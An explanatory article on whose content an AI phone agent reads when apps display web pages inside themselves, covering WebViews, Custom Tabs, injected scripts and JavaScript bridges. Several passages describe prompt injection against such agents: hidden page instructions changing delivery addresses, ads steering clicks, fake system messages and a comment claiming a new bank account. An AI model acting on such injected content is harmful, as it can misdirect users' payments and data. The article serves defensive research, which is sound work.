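# How AI agents can tell whose content they are reading when apps display web pages inside themselves

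## What happens when an agent reads a web page inside another app?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by reading an interface and issuing taps, keystrokes or other commands. Such agents are now consumer products. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) reports that letting Google's Gemini assistant operate phone apps for grocery shopping, food orders and rides was imperfect but felt futuristic.

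The screen an agent reads usually combines content from more than one source. The operating system draws part of it, and an app draws another part. The app may be showing a web page, which may include an advertisement and comments from strangers. The agent has to decide which of these sources to believe and which, if any, to obey.

Suppose a user tells a phone agent to pay an invoice linked in a chat message. When the agent taps the link, the chat app (the host app) opens the supplier's page in its in-app browser, a screen that keeps the user inside the chat app, instead of passing the link to the phone's browser. The page shows the amount due, a payment button, an advertisement and, further down, a comment from another customer. While the agent is reading, a notification appears over the page.

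The system merges all this into one picture, the composited screen. The table divides that picture into layers. A layer is a part of the screen that one party controls, though the columns show that "controls" is meant loosely. Some entries depend on whether the in-app browser is a WebView, which the chat app runs, or a Custom Tab, which the user's own browser runs.

| Layer | Who wrote it | Who can alter it | What its code can read of the other layers |
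|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The app that sent it; the system draws the box | The sending app and the system | Nothing |
| Chat app's own controls and messages | The app's developer; contacts write the messages | The chat app | WebView: the supplier's page. Custom Tab: very little |
| Bar above the page | WebView: the chat app, if there is a bar. Custom Tab: the browser | The same party; in a Custom Tab the chat app can also tint it and add buttons | WebView: whatever the chat app can read. Custom Tab: the page |
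| Supplier's page | The supplier | The supplier; in a WebView, the chat app too | Its own content and the comment, but not the inside of the advertisement |
| Advertisement | The advertiser | The advertiser; the supplier can move or remove it | Nothing outside itself |
| Customer comment | A stranger | The supplier, and perhaps the stranger | Nothing, so long as the site treats it as plain text |

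### Who draws the address bar

In an ordinary browser, an agent can easily tell whose page it is reading from the host name in the address bar. The browser draws that bar, and a website cannot choose which host name appears there. The browser also has its own entry in the phone's list of running apps, so the page is not displayed inside another app.

A WebView is a browser component that an app embeds and controls. It has no address bar or navigation buttons, and by default it only shows a web page, according to Google's *Build web apps in WebView*. The host app draws everything around the page. If the chat app shows an address at the top, the accuracy of that address depends on the chat app's developer.

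The host app also decides where links open. By default, tapping a link inside a WebView opens the phone's browser, but the developer can override this so that every link loads in place. OWASP's *MASTG-KNOW-0018*, part of a security-testing guide for mobile apps, describes this override as the worst-case configuration because any page can then load unless the app checks addresses. In the invoice example, a link in the customer's comment could replace the supplier's page with a stranger's without changing the chat app's interface around it.

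A Custom Tab is an Android in-app browser run by the user's regular browser. The browser draws the toolbar, but the host app can choose its colour and add a few actions. The tab shares the browser's cookies and saved passwords, so a user who has signed in to the supplier's site stays signed in. Apple's nearest equivalent is SFSafariViewController. It has a read-only address field with a security indicator, and the host app cannot see what the user does in it, according to Apple's *SFSafariViewController*. Apple directs developers who want to customise or interact with the page to WKWebView, the iOS counterpart of WebView.

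Because a Custom Tab opens in the browser where the user is logged in, Chrome's developers limit what the host app can see and do. According to Chromium's *Chrome Custom Tabs Security FAQ*, the app receives coarse signals about the user's engagement that do not reveal the page's content or identity. It learns the page's address if the user taps one of the app's own buttons. It can also exchange messages with the page under the name of a website that it can prove it controls. It cannot access cookies or passwords, get full access to the page's content, or insert arbitrary scripts.

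A Custom Tab, however, usually sits in the same Android task (the stack of screens that users see as one app) as the host app, and the host app may be able to draw over the page or the toolbar. The Chromium project acknowledges that a malicious app could use this for phishing, and that the user's existing login may make the fake more convincing. Apple forbids developers to obscure SFSafariViewController behind other views, but only as a condition of its App Store rules. So even with a Custom Tab or SFSafariViewController, an address bar in the composited screen is good evidence of where the page comes from, but not proof.

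Google's *In-app browsing using Embedded Web* recommends Custom Tabs for other people's websites and WebViews for an app's own web content, among other uses. Practice has been different. *Whatcha Lookin’ At* (Kuchhal, Ramakrishnan and Li, 2024) analysed the code of about 146,500 Android apps, drawn from a January 2023 list and each with at least 100,000 downloads. About 55.7% used WebViews, about 20% used Custom Tabs and about 15% used both. These figures are a poor guide to in-app browsing because advertising was the main use of WebViews and code analysis also counts code that never runs.

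In a smaller but more relevant test, they installed the 1,000 most downloaded apps in the set and looked for places where users post links. Eleven apps opened such links in an in-app browser, and ten of them had built it on WebView. The numbers are old and the sample is small, but WebView is still the safer guess for how the chat app opens the invoice. It is also the more worrying possibility, because the chat app can then add its own scripts to the supplier's page and open a JavaScript bridge, a channel through which the page's scripts can call the app's functions.

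### Origins, frames and the DOM

Browsers keep parties apart by origin, which is the scheme, host name and port from which content was loaded. Two pages at `https://example.com` share an origin even if their paths differ. The same host over unencrypted http is a different origin because the scheme differs.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts from one origin from reading content from another. According to web.dev's *same origin policy*, a guide for web developers, browsers generally let a page embed material from another origin but block it from reading that material. A form may also send what the user types to a different origin. The invoice page's origin therefore shows where the page came from but not where the payment details will go.

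A frame is a web page displayed inside another web page. The advertisement in the example is a frame from the advertiser's origin. The supplier's scripts can position or delete the frame but cannot read its contents, and the advertiser's scripts cannot read the invoice around the frame.

The browser keeps a tree of objects for each page, called the Document Object Model or DOM, with a node for every heading, button and run of text. *Document Object Model (DOM)*, on Mozilla's developer reference site MDN, explains that scripts can use the DOM to change a page's structure, style or content. The invoice total, the payment button and the frame are all nodes in the supplier's DOM, but the advertisement's elements inside the frame belong to a separate tree that the supplier's scripts cannot reach.

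The customer's comment does not get this treatment. The supplier's server sends it with the rest of the page, so it has the supplier's origin and sits in the supplier's DOM, a few branches away from the total. The same-origin policy therefore treats the comment as the supplier's own content.

The policy also applies only to scripts. A person looking at the phone sees the invoice, the advertisement and the notification together, and so does an agent working from the screen. The agent can then type what it read in one layer into another, moving information between origins without the browser restricting it.

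### How the agent reads and acts

An agent works in a loop. The developer's software sends the model the user's request and a picture of the screen, and the model returns an action, such as a click or a scroll. The software performs the action and sends back a new picture of the screen, repeating this until the model returns no more actions. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, and Google's documentation for its own tool describe nearly the same loop. In Google's tool, the response can also include a safety decision that allows the action, blocks it or requires the user's confirmation.

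Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, split each turn of the loop into two stages:

$$a_t = \mathrm{Generate}(U, H_t, o_t), \qquad \ell_t = \mathrm{Ground}(a_t, o_t)$$

$U$ is the user's instruction, $H_t$ is what the agent has retained from earlier steps, and $o_t$ is its observation of the screen at step $t$. The first stage produces $a_t$, an action described by its meaning, such as "tap the payment button". The second stage turns $a_t$ into commands, $\ell_t$, such as a tap at particular coordinates. A single model may do both at once.

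The observation appears in both formulas, so hostile content can do harm in two ways. Choudhary and colleagues give the example of an agent that must copy a customer review into the description field of a product form. An instruction inside the review could lead the agent to choose the title field instead. Even if the agent chose the correct field, a misleading advertisement could make it click in the wrong place.

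The observation usually takes one of three forms, or a mixture of them.

- A screenshot is the composited screen as an image. It includes whatever other apps have drawn over the top.
- The accessibility tree is a structured list of on-screen elements, made for assistive software such as screen readers. Browsers derive theirs from the DOM, and each entry can have a name, a description, a role (button, link, list) and a state (ticked, expanded), according to MDN's *Accessibility tree*.
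- The DOM itself is available when the agent drives a browser directly. OpenAI, for instance, supports a set-up in which the model writes short scripts to inspect the page.

Phone agents mostly work without the DOM. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sorts phone agents from independent developers into those that read screenshots, those that read the accessibility tree or a similar description of the layout, and hybrids. Of the five open-source agents examined in the paper, four relied on screenshots and one combined screenshots with the layout. Each kind of input omits information that another includes, and none is designed to record who wrote what.

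### Control and trust

Prompt injection is text or an image placed in content so that a model treats it as instructions. It works because the model takes in the user's request and the contents of the screen together, and nothing forces it to follow instructions only from the request. Google warns in *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* that the malicious instructions may be visible to the agent but not to the user, and that they could lead to a changed delivery address or an order the user never confirmed. OpenAI also mentions interface elements that imitate messages from the user or the system. These are a particular problem when an app displays a web page inside itself, because the page can display a convincing notification.

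The companies that sell these models do not consider the problem solved. Anthropic acknowledges in *Computer use tool* that its model Claude sometimes "follows commands found in content even when they conflict with your instructions". It has trained Claude to resist such commands and runs classifiers on screenshots to flag suspect content. Google offers developers a similar scan, which is off by default.

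Consumer products also have the user check some actions. Gemini may stop and hand over control for passwords, payment details and completing a transaction, so it would probably not press the final button on the invoice. By then, however, the agent would have opened the page, read the amount and perhaps filled in the form, and somebody else's text might have shaped the payment the user is approving. According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, Gemini is also confined to apps that the user allows. This protects the user's other apps but does little about a page in a WebView, which is already inside the chat app.

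OpenAI's advice to developers is stricter. It says to treat everything on the screen as untrusted and count only the user's direct instructions as permission. This is a sound rule about permission, but it isn't enough on its own. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice whose amount and account number appear only on the page, the agent has to take those details from a source it has no general reason to trust.

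Two questions therefore apply to every layer. Who controls this piece of the screen? And what may the agent trust it for?

Knowing which site a page came from doesn't tell an agent who wrote everything on it. Even if the page really is the supplier's, on the right host and over an encrypted connection, the comment underneath could falsely claim that the supplier has moved to a new bank account. An agent that trusted everything from the supplier's origin would then send the money to a stranger, even though it had checked the origin correctly and the comment contained no instruction. The notification raises the same problem, because the system draws the box but another app supplies the words.

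A low-trust source can still be useful. If the user had asked what customers think of the supplier, the comment would be the right thing to read. Choudhary and colleagues handle this with endorsement, a controlled step that accepts a value from an untrusted source for a trusted use. In their example, the review may supply the text that the agent types, while the trusted part of the screen and the user's instruction determine which field the text goes into. In the invoice case, the page could supply an amount and an account number for the one payment the user asked for, but it could not add a second payment.

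Their scheme needs to know in advance which elements are trusted. In their tests, they trust the application's developer, count the developer's own interface as trusted and everything from third parties as untrusted, and assume that the software running the agent already has a list of which elements are which. That is a reasonable starting point for a single website, but the invoice screen has two developers, and each has different third parties. For the chat app's developer, the supplier's whole page is third-party content. For the supplier, the third parties are the advertiser, the customer and the chat app, which can rewrite the invoice if it displays the page in a WebView.

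## What can an app do to the web page it displays?

If the chat app opens the supplier's invoice in a WebView, the app can change the invoice after it arrives. The encrypted connection protects the page only between the supplier's server and the phone. After that, the chat app controls the component that displays the page, and both Android and iOS give developers documented ways to alter the page.

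### Scripts, substitute pages and device data

The most direct way for an app to act on a page is to run a script in it. Beer explains in *Bridging Realms* (2024), a thesis at TU Wien, that an Android app can pass a script to its WebView, which runs it in the context of the displayed website. An injected script like this is code that the host app adds and the page's owner did not write. The WebView treats it like one of the supplier's own, so the same-origin policy does not stop it from reading the invoice total, changing the account number or recording what the user types into the payment form. The app can also read and set the site's cookies, the small records that keep a user signed in.

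An app can also load its own HTML instead of the supplier's page and set the web address that the WebView treats as the source. Datta, Diamantaris and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Boundary Mobile Tracking*, call this HTML spoofing. Of the 4,597 apps that they observed loading WebViews, 2,710 called the Android function that makes it possible. Calling the function doesn't prove that an app forged a page, because apps also use it to show their own material, such as the customer-support screens that Kuchhal and colleagues describe.

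Finally, an app can give a page information that a website normally couldn't get, such as the phone's advertising ID, a resettable code that advertisers use to recognise the same phone in different apps. The app can insert this data into the page with a script, add it to the address that the WebView requests, or supply it when the page requests it through a JavaScript bridge. The app can also share its permissions. For example, if the user has allowed it to use the phone's location, it can let scripts in a WebView do the same without a second prompt. In *Tracking Without Borders*, Weerasekara, Moreno and colleagues (2025) found that 54% of the attempts they observed by WebView scripts to access the location, microphone or camera succeeded because the app or a component inside it had granted access.

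### Why the supplier and the reader may see no sign

The change happens on the phone, after the supplier's server has sent the right page, so the server's records look normal unless the altered page sends something back. According to Kuchhal and colleagues, requests from an Android WebView carry a header that names the host app. From this header, the supplier can learn that its invoice is open inside the chat app, but not what the app does to it.

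The supplier could include a script that checks the page for interference, but this has been unreliable on iPhones since December 2020, when Apple began to let apps run scripts in a separate environment. Those scripts have full access to the page, but the page's own scripts cannot detect them. Apple made this change to stop websites from interfering with browser extensions. The supplier's script could still find changes to the page's content, such as a rewritten total, because they appear in the DOM, but it could not detect a script that only reads the page.

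To the person using the phone, the supplier's words and the chat app's words can look identical. If there is an address above the page, it can stay the same even when the text changes.

### Krause's test of iPhone apps

Injected scripts became a public issue in August 2022, when software developer Felix Krause published two blog posts about them. He had built a plain web page that replaced some of the browser's standard functions with versions that recorded each call before running it. If an app's script called one of those functions, the page could list the call.

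Krause's first post covered Meta's apps. When he opened the page inside Instagram, Facebook and Messenger on an iPhone, all three inserted a script named pcm.js and added code that ran whenever the user selected text. When he opened it from Telegram, which used SFSafariViewController, the page recorded nothing.

A week later, Krause (2022) released the test page to the public in *Announcing InAppBrowser.com* and gave results for seven iPhone apps with their own in-app browsers. TikTok and the three Meta apps added code that monitored or modified outside websites. Amazon's app only read descriptive data about the page, and he detected no scripts from Snapchat or Robinhood. TikTok's code subscribed to every tap and every keystroke, which would include a card number typed on a payment page. Instagram's subscribed to taps and to the selection of items such as text fields.

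When an app subscribes to an event, its code runs whenever that event happens. Krause acknowledged that he could not see whether the code then stored or sent anything, and he later added a notice stressing that the post did not claim any data was being logged or sent. His test also could not detect scripts in Apple's separate environment or tracking by the app's own code outside the page, so the blank results for Snapchat and Robinhood did not rule out either.

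TikTok confirmed that the code existed but said it was "used only for debugging, troubleshooting and performance monitoring". We have only the company's word for how it was used.

Meta told Krause that pcm.js helped it respect users' answers to Apple's tracking prompt by combining events, such as purchases, before Meta used them for advertising and measurement. Krause corrected his post, which had misidentified the script as the Meta Pixel, a tracking tool that website owners install themselves. Meta said the text-selection code was left over from older versions of iOS and that Meta shared selected text only if the user chose to. TechSpot's *Meta can track users through its Facebook and Instagram in-app browsers* reported that Meta also said it asked for consent before saving payment details for autofill.

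Krause asked why Instagram did not open links in the phone's browser, as Meta's own WhatsApp did. Meta answered that it needed the injected script to check that data from the in-app browser was genuine, and that SFSafariViewController did not support this. Krause thought this did not answer his question, and he had a point, since no data would come from an in-app browser if Instagram did not have one. Meta closed his report, saying the behaviour was intentional and not a privacy concern.

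### What injected scripts do in popular Android apps

Kuchhal and colleagues examined the ten Android apps they had found opening users' links in a WebView. They loaded a page of their own in each app, recorded the app's instructions to the WebView, and logged the browser functions that injected scripts used. Six of the apps injected scripts. Datta and colleagues later retested nine of the ten, using each for ten minutes. The tenth, Kik, was no longer available.

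| App | Scripts that Kuchhal and colleagues found | Scripts that Datta and colleagues found later |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Autofill, counts of page elements, page fingerprints, loading times | Autofill, page fingerprints, loading times; also image collection, clicks and scroll depth |
| LinkedIn | Measurement of network performance | Advertising measurement |
| Snapchat | None | Performance measurement |
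| Twitter | None | A setting for the Grok AI model |
| Pinterest and Reddit | None | None |
| Moj | Google advertising code | The same, and device data from an advertising component |
| Chingari | Google advertising code | None |
| Kik | Code for several advertising networks | Not tested |

The page fingerprints are short codes computed from a page's text and structure. Comments in Meta's code indicated that Meta used them to detect cloaking, in which a website shows a harmless page to reviewers and a different one to users. Kik contacted more than 15 advertising addresses on average on news sites and other pages with a lot of content, but on the test page its script read the page without changing it. Kuchhal and colleagues suspected that the script inserted advertisements selectively but could not confirm it.

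The columns may differ because the apps were updated or because the methods differed. A finding about a named app goes out of date quickly, and it may not hold for the same app on another kind of phone. Krause found Twitter and Reddit using SFSafariViewController on iPhones, while Kuchhal and colleagues found both using WebViews on Android.

### How common injection is

Ten apps are too few for a general estimate. The larger studies cover thousands of apps, but they count almost anything an app loads into a WebView, and much of that is advertising.

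Beer drew 1,000 apps at random from about 46,400 that each had more than a million downloads. His tool analysed each app's code to find routes to the points where the app loads a WebView. It then ran the app along those routes on an emulated phone and substituted a test page that recorded injected scripts. The tool triggered 508 launches in 196 apps and recorded injection in 50 of those apps. That is about a quarter of the 196, which is a more useful base than the full 1,000 because most of the other apps never opened a WebView during the test. The true share is probably higher, because the tool missed many launches. In ten apps that Beer had examined by hand, it triggered only 54% of the launches that a user could reach.

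Weerasekara and colleagues tested 10,971 apps and routed their traffic through six regions, because advertising varies by region. Third-party software development kits (SDKs) made 84% of the changes to WebViews' default settings. SDKs are ready-made components that developers build into their apps, often to show advertisements. Advertisers bid for each advertising slot as it comes up, so neither the app's developer nor the SDK's maker knows in advance whose scripts will run there. The WebViews contacted 4,129 domains during the tests, and 29% of these belonged to known advertising and tracking services.

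Datta and colleagues made the most direct measurement of data passing from apps into pages. In March and April 2025, they ran 10,000 apps on physical phones, chosen equally from popular, moderately popular and obscure ones. Their system, WebViewTracer, recorded what an app's code passed to a WebView and what the scripts inside did with it.

| Behaviour | Apps | Share of apps that loaded WebViews |
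|---|---|---|
| Loaded a WebView | 4,597 | 100% |
| Injected anything | 4,366 | 95% |
| Injected data that web pages cannot normally get | 2,989 | 65% |
| Sent such data over the network | 2,711 | 59% |

The 95% includes harmless cases, because Datta and colleagues count any information that reaches a page's scripts from the app, and some apps merely run an empty script to check that the page has loaded. The 65% also mixes trivial items with sensitive ones. The most common item was the version number of Google's advertising software, which 62% of apps passed to the page, while 23% passed the advertising ID and about 10% passed the phone's location. But the automated testing reached only about half of the WebViews that people found by hand, so the true totals are probably higher.

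Third-party components were responsible for 96% of the injections, and the apps' own code for less than 4%. The chat app's developer could therefore honestly describe how the app treats web pages and still be wrong.

### Ordinary reasons to change a page

Much of this helps the user, especially when the app and the website belong to the same company. Krause gives the example of an airline that reuses its website's seat selection page in its app. If the app could not pass the user's login to the page, the user would have to sign in again to choose a seat. He also praises the payment app Venmo, which showed its own pages in its own in-app browser but switched to SFSafariViewController when the user tapped an outside link.

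Beer sorted the scripts in his sample by purpose. Some changed a page's appearance. For example, a Japanese map app set the text colour and size of its terms of use. Others carried messages between an app and its own web-based interface. A television channel's app stopped videos from playing in the page and opened them in its own player.

He found nothing clearly malicious, but one case was borderline. An app for downloading Instagram videos, with more than ten million downloads, displayed Instagram's login page and repeatedly read the username field. After a successful login, it kept the user's cookies so that it could fetch videos. Users wanted the videos, but nothing on Instagram's login page showed them that another company was reading it. Kuchhal and colleagues also cite earlier work by X. Zhang and colleagues, who found mostly benign changes to web pages but also a handful of apps that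 stole cookies or login details.

Login and payment are weaker reasons for using a WebView when the site belongs to somebody else. The host app needs confirmation that the user has signed in or paid, but it doesn't need access to the password or card number. Kuchhal and colleagues recommend Custom Tabs for both. Facebook stopped accepting logins through WebViews in October 2021 because of phishing, but its own app continued to open other companies' websites in a WebView.

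### What Custom Tabs prevent, and what they leak

A host app cannot inject scripts into a Custom Tab or SFSafariViewController. Apple's App-Bound Domains feature also restricts an app's control to websites its developer has listed, but in 2022 it was optional and Krause thought few apps used it.

The host app can still learn about the user from the signals it receives about a Custom Tab. Kuchhal and colleagues report that Beer and other researchers showed how an app could use these signals as a "cross-site oracle", a way to learn about the user's dealings with a website, such as whether the user is signed in, without reading the page. Kuchhal and colleagues consider the attacks shown to date far less serious than those already in use against WebViews. These leaks also do not let the app change the page's content.

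### What a correct address tells an agent

None of these researchers tested AI agents, but we can infer from their work that a correct web address does not even show an agent that every word on the page came from that site. The customer's comment at least came from the supplier's server, but the invoice loaded from the supplier's real address could still display an account number that the chat app had written. If the app had substituted a whole page, even the address reported by the WebView would be one that the app had chosen. Reading the DOM instead of a screenshot would not solve this, because the altered text looks like any other text there.

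An app's changes to a page can mislead an agent even when they aren't hostile. Beer describes the shopping app Myprotein, which opens its company's own website in a WebView and removes Google Pay and Apple Pay from the checkout. An agent working in that app could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the website does not accept Google Pay.

The same access lets the host app read what an agent types into a page in a WebView, such as a card number. Checking the supplier's identity covers only one of the two parties that will have access to the number.

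For most reading tasks, an agent that takes a page in a WebView at face value will usually be right. Studies by Beer and by Kuchhal and colleagues examined what injected scripts were for, and neither reports an app changing a price or an account number on another company's site. For a payment, though, the agent would do better to open the page in the phone's own browser, which is also Krause's advice to people, because one altered line can send the money to the wrong person.

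## What can a web page do to the app that displays it?

The chat app can rewrite the supplier's invoice, and the supplier's page can also affect the chat app if the developer has connected the WebView to the rest of the app. The advertisement inside the page can use the same connection.

Companies often want their own web pages, when shown inside their own apps, to read the app's private data or open its payment panel. A page in an ordinary browser cannot do this, so they build a JavaScript bridge. This becomes a problem when the same WebView shows somebody else's page, which may be able to use the bridge too.

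### How a JavaScript bridge works

Android offers three kinds of bridge. The oldest, `addJavascriptInterface`, takes its name from the command that creates it and works in every version of WebView. Android Developers' *Access native APIs with JavaScript bridge*, part of Google's documentation for people who write apps, describes how it works:

1. The developer writes an object in Java or Kotlin, the usual languages for Android apps, and marks the methods (the object's functions) that web pages may call.
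2. The running app registers the object with a WebView under a name of the developer's choice.
3. When the WebView loads a page, it makes an object of that name available to the page's scripts.
4. A script calls one of the marked methods. The script waits while the method runs inside the app, then receives the result.

The script chooses which method to call and what values to pass, and the method runs as part of the app, with the app's permissions and access to its data. Android Developers mentions ordinary uses such as fingerprint prompts, panels that slide up from the bottom of the screen, and access to encrypted databases on the phone.

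Suppose the chat company also runs a shop, and its app has a bridge with two methods for the shop's pages. One returns the user's name and phone number so a page can fill in a form. The other opens the chat app's own payment panel with a given payee and amount. If the app opens the supplier's invoice in the same WebView, the invoice's scripts can call both methods.

This makes it harder for an agent to tell whose content it is reading. The payment panel would be genuine, since the chat app drew it, but a script on the page would have supplied the payee and the amount. An agent that trusted the panel because it belonged to the chat app would be relying on whoever wrote the script for those details.

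### The early flaw, and how Android 4.2 narrowed it

In the first versions of Android, developers did not mark methods, so a script could call every public method of a registered object, including those that all Java objects inherit. One of the inherited methods gave scripts a way to run system commands, so a page could do far more than the developer intended. According to Chromium's engineering note *WebView Java Bridge (WebView#addJavascriptInterface())*, the bridge "wasn't very much secure" from the beginning.

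Android 4.2 introduced the marking step, but only for apps whose developers had declared them built for that version or later, so older apps remained exposed even on new phones. An update to Android 4.4 then blocked the dangerous inherited method for every app. The Android Developers security page *WebView* still recommends building for Android 5.0 or later because scripts on earlier versions could reach an object's public data fields.

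Few phones still run these versions. But the repair only limited which methods a script could call, without restricting whose scripts could call them.

### Why the advertisement gets the bridge too

The WebView places the registered object in every frame on the page, whatever the frame's origin. In the invoice example, the advertiser's scripts can therefore call the chat app's methods, even though the same-origin policy still stops them from reading the invoice. The advertiser could obtain the user's phone number or open the payment panel with a payee of its choosing.

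The chat app has no reliable way to refuse, because `addJavascriptInterface` has no access control by origin and the app cannot safely find out which frame made a call. Android Developers warns against checking the WebView's current address before answering, because that address may be inaccurate and does not identify the frame that called. If the advertiser's frame made the call, the app could see the supplier's address, approve the request and give the data to the advertiser.

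The bridge can also carry information between frames that the browser otherwise keeps apart, because they all use the same object in the app. In Chromium's example, the object has one method for storing a password and another for retrieving it, so any frame can fetch a password that another frame stored. Chromium recommends registering an object that holds no data and only creates a separate set of objects for each frame. This keeps each frame's data separate, but every frame can still call the methods.

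The customer's comment cannot call anything as long as the supplier's site treats it as plain text. If the site mistakenly lets the comment run as code, that code runs with the supplier's origin and can use the bridge just as the supplier's own scripts can. Android Developers lists this among the risks of a bridge. Even an app that could identify the calling frame would not detect the problem, because the call would come from the invoice itself.

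### Frames and popups that are safe in a browser

An untrusted frame can also cause trouble without directly calling an exposed method. In *Iframes/Popups Are Dangerous in Mobile WebView*, Yang, Huang and Gu examined what happens to the web's usual rules for frames and popups when an app removes the browser's address bar and tabs. They assumed that the host app and the main page were trustworthy but that one frame inside the page was not. The invoice example fits this assumption because the chat app and the supplier are honest and the advertisement is dishonest.

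They named the weaknesses they found differential context vulnerabilities, because the same behaviour is harmless in one context and dangerous in another.

| What the frame does | What limits the harm in a browser | What can happen in a WebView |
|---|---|---|
| Hides its origin | The main page normally has a distinct origin | The frame gets past origin checks on messages and bridge calls |
| Opens or closes a popup | The tab bar shows which pages are open | A fake page covers the real one |
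| Sends the main page to another address | The address bar shows the new address | A fake page replaces the real one without an obvious sign |

The first weakness arises when an app loads its main page from a file on the phone or from HTML supplied by the app's code. Such a page can have a generic origin that other content can share. If an untrusted frame gets the same origin, comparing origins cannot distinguish the frame from the main page.

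The third weakness is that browsers often let a frame redirect the page around it. They allow this deliberately, partly so that legitimate sites can escape from pages that have framed them without permission. In a browser, the address bar shows the change, but a WebView may not have one, so users may not notice the change. Yang and colleagues showed that the app of Huntington, an American bank, used a WebView for resetting passwords, and that the reset page contained a frame from a tracking company. That frame could replace the reset page with a fake one that asked for bank details.

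To find out how common these weaknesses were, Yang and colleagues built a tool that analysed the code of 11,341 popular apps that combine web content with ordinary app code. It flagged 38.4% of them as potentially vulnerable. These apps contained 13,384 potentially vulnerable WebViews and 27,754 potential vulnerabilities. About 1.5% of the tool's findings were false alarms. The researchers also confirmed vulnerabilities by hand in well-known apps, including Facebook, Instagram, Skype, Uber, some banking apps and three password managers. The security teams at Android and Facebook were among those who confirmed the findings.

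The 38.4% figure is a poor guide to today's apps because the study dates from a time when nearly 90% of Android devices ran version 5.0 or later, and many of the apps have probably changed since. An attacker must also get hostile content into one of a vulnerable WebView's frames before exploiting it. The study's explanation for the weaknesses still holds. Yang and colleagues attribute them to differences between WebViews and browsers rather than to programming mistakes, which makes them hard for an app's developer to remove.

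Some apps had added their own address bars, but these did not always prevent phishing. Facebook Messenger used a shared component whose address bar had a timing flaw, so an untrusted frame could still carry out phishing. The same flaw appeared in other apps, including some that did not use Facebook's component.

As a remedy, the researchers modified the WebView component. Developers would include the modified version in their apps and give it a list of trusted domains. It worked, with negligible slowdown, on the apps the researchers tested, but it protected only apps whose developers adopted it.

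To an agent that reads screenshots, a popup that covers the invoice looks much like the next step of the payment, because in both cases a new page appears after the agent taps something. If the chat app doesn't show the page's address, the agent can't tell from the screenshot whether the supplier or the advertiser opened the page.

### Who can write the advertisement

Parties other than the advertiser might also put hostile content into a frame. Yang and colleagues point out that an advertising domain can expire and pass to a new owner. If the frame arrives over an unencrypted connection, anyone who controls the network, such as the operator of a free Wi-Fi hotspot, can change its content in transit.

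Android blocks unencrypted web traffic by default, but developers can opt out. *Plain Text, Plain Risks* (Beer, Roth and colleagues, 2026) examined 189,779 Google Play apps and found that 33.74%, or about 64,000, did so. The researchers then ran 35,000 apps. Of those that opted out, 69.96% also relaxed the rule on mixed content, which controls whether an encrypted page may load parts of itself without encryption. The researchers observed unencrypted traffic in 2,790 apps.

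The last figure is about 8% of the apps they ran, far below the share that opted out. Opting out only permits unencrypted traffic, so the 8% is better evidence of actual exposure, though it may be too low because an automated run can miss parts of an app.

Some of the vulnerable apps had more than ten million installations, and the possible attacks ranged from phishing to complete takeover of the app. Beer and colleagues also found a major advertising library that delivered ads unencrypted, which they say exposed billions of users to interception.

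Developers' explanations for the insecure settings often involved third-party advertising libraries that required them or a misunderstanding of what WebView's security modes did. The first problem is harder to deal with, because better documentation will not help a developer whose income depends on a library that needs unencrypted traffic.

In the invoice example, the supplier's page could arrive encrypted from the right address while its advertisement arrived unencrypted. A stranger on the café's Wi-Fi could then replace the advertisement's script with their own. If the chat app had registered the old kind of bridge, that script could call the app's methods.

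### What data crosses the bridge

The damage a script can do depends on which methods the developer exposed. A method that changes the colour of a toolbar is of little use to an attacker. Finding the dangerous methods requires tracing data from the app's code into the page's scripts and back, but most analysis tools support only one of the two languages.

*A Hybrid Information Flow Analysis Framework for Android Hybrid Apps* (Prakash, Kjærgaard and Tiwari, 2026) presents MifDroid, a tool that tracks data as it passes between an app and the web page it displays. In the paper's example, an app has one bridge method that retrieves a password and another that writes text to a public output. A script in the page calls the first and passes the result to the second. The two methods look unconnected in the app's code because only the page's script connects them.

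MifDroid starts by reading the app's code for the names of bridge objects, the addresses that each WebView loads, and the scripts that the app injects. Apps often assemble these values only while running, so the tool then runs the app and tries to record the missing ones. It then works out whether each bridge method may return confidential data to the page and whether it may let a value from the page reach the app's internal data. Finally, it uses these results to check the page's scripts.

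The researchers tested the tool on 338 apps that used `addJavascriptInterface`, out of 4,126 in F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps. Reading the code produced 444 entries about how apps and pages communicated. Running the apps added 662 more and raised the share of values that the tool could resolve from 36.5% to 74.5%. For 115 apps, reading the code alone had produced no bridge-related entries.

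MifDroid reported 14 vulnerable data flows. The apps' maintainers accepted and fixed five of them, and the other nine were still open when the researchers submitted the paper.

Finding fourteen flows in 338 apps suggests that only a small share of bridges are dangerous. But about a quarter of the values remained unresolved, and open-source apps may differ from the commercial apps that most people use. Prakash and colleagues also used a narrower measure than Yang and colleagues, so their result does not show that apps have become safer since the earlier study.

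Data that flows from a page into the app deserves as much attention as leaks. If the chat app stores a value from a page and later displays it on one of its own screens, an agent will find the page's words in the chat app's layer. Even a perfect record of which party drew each part of the screen would not show that those words came from the page.

### Using the app's permissions without a bridge

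A page may be able to use the host app's permissions even if the developer never built a bridge. When a website in an ordinary browser requests the phone's location, camera or microphone, the browser asks the user whether to allow that site. In an Android WebView, the request goes to the host app, and the developer decides how the app responds. The WebView refuses these requests by default, but some developers have written code that approves them all.

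Nguyen and Stock examined 276,760 Google Play apps for *Open Access Alert*, a study presented in August 2025. They found 54,605 that created a WebView and allowed it to run JavaScript. In 12,109 of these, or about 22%, the code contained signs that the app failed to control websites' requests properly.

They then tested whether a second app, with no permission to use the location, camera or microphone, could take advantage of this. The second app started one of the flagged apps and had it load a website, which then requested the data. In this kind of attack, known as a confused deputy attack, a program with less authority tricks one with more into acting on its behalf. The researchers demonstrated it with 2,219 of the flagged apps. They only started each app and did not work through its screens, so the true number may be higher.

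Some of the affected apps were browsers, and some had more than 500 million installations. Nguyen and Stock notified developers and found that many misunderstood the problem. A user who gives a weather app access to the phone's location has not agreed to share it with every site the app opens, but a developer can easily treat the two as the same decision. iPhones are less exposed because websites on them must get the user's permission through iOS itself.

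An agent that followed a link inside one of these Android apps could reveal the user's location in the same way. In a browser, the agent would see a permission prompt and could refuse it or leave it to the user. The affected apps show no prompt, so even a cautious agent reading the screen would not get the chance to do either.

### When a page breaks out of the WebView

Developers give pages access to the app through bridges and permissions, whether or not they realize it. A flaw in the browser engine can give a page more access than the developer granted.

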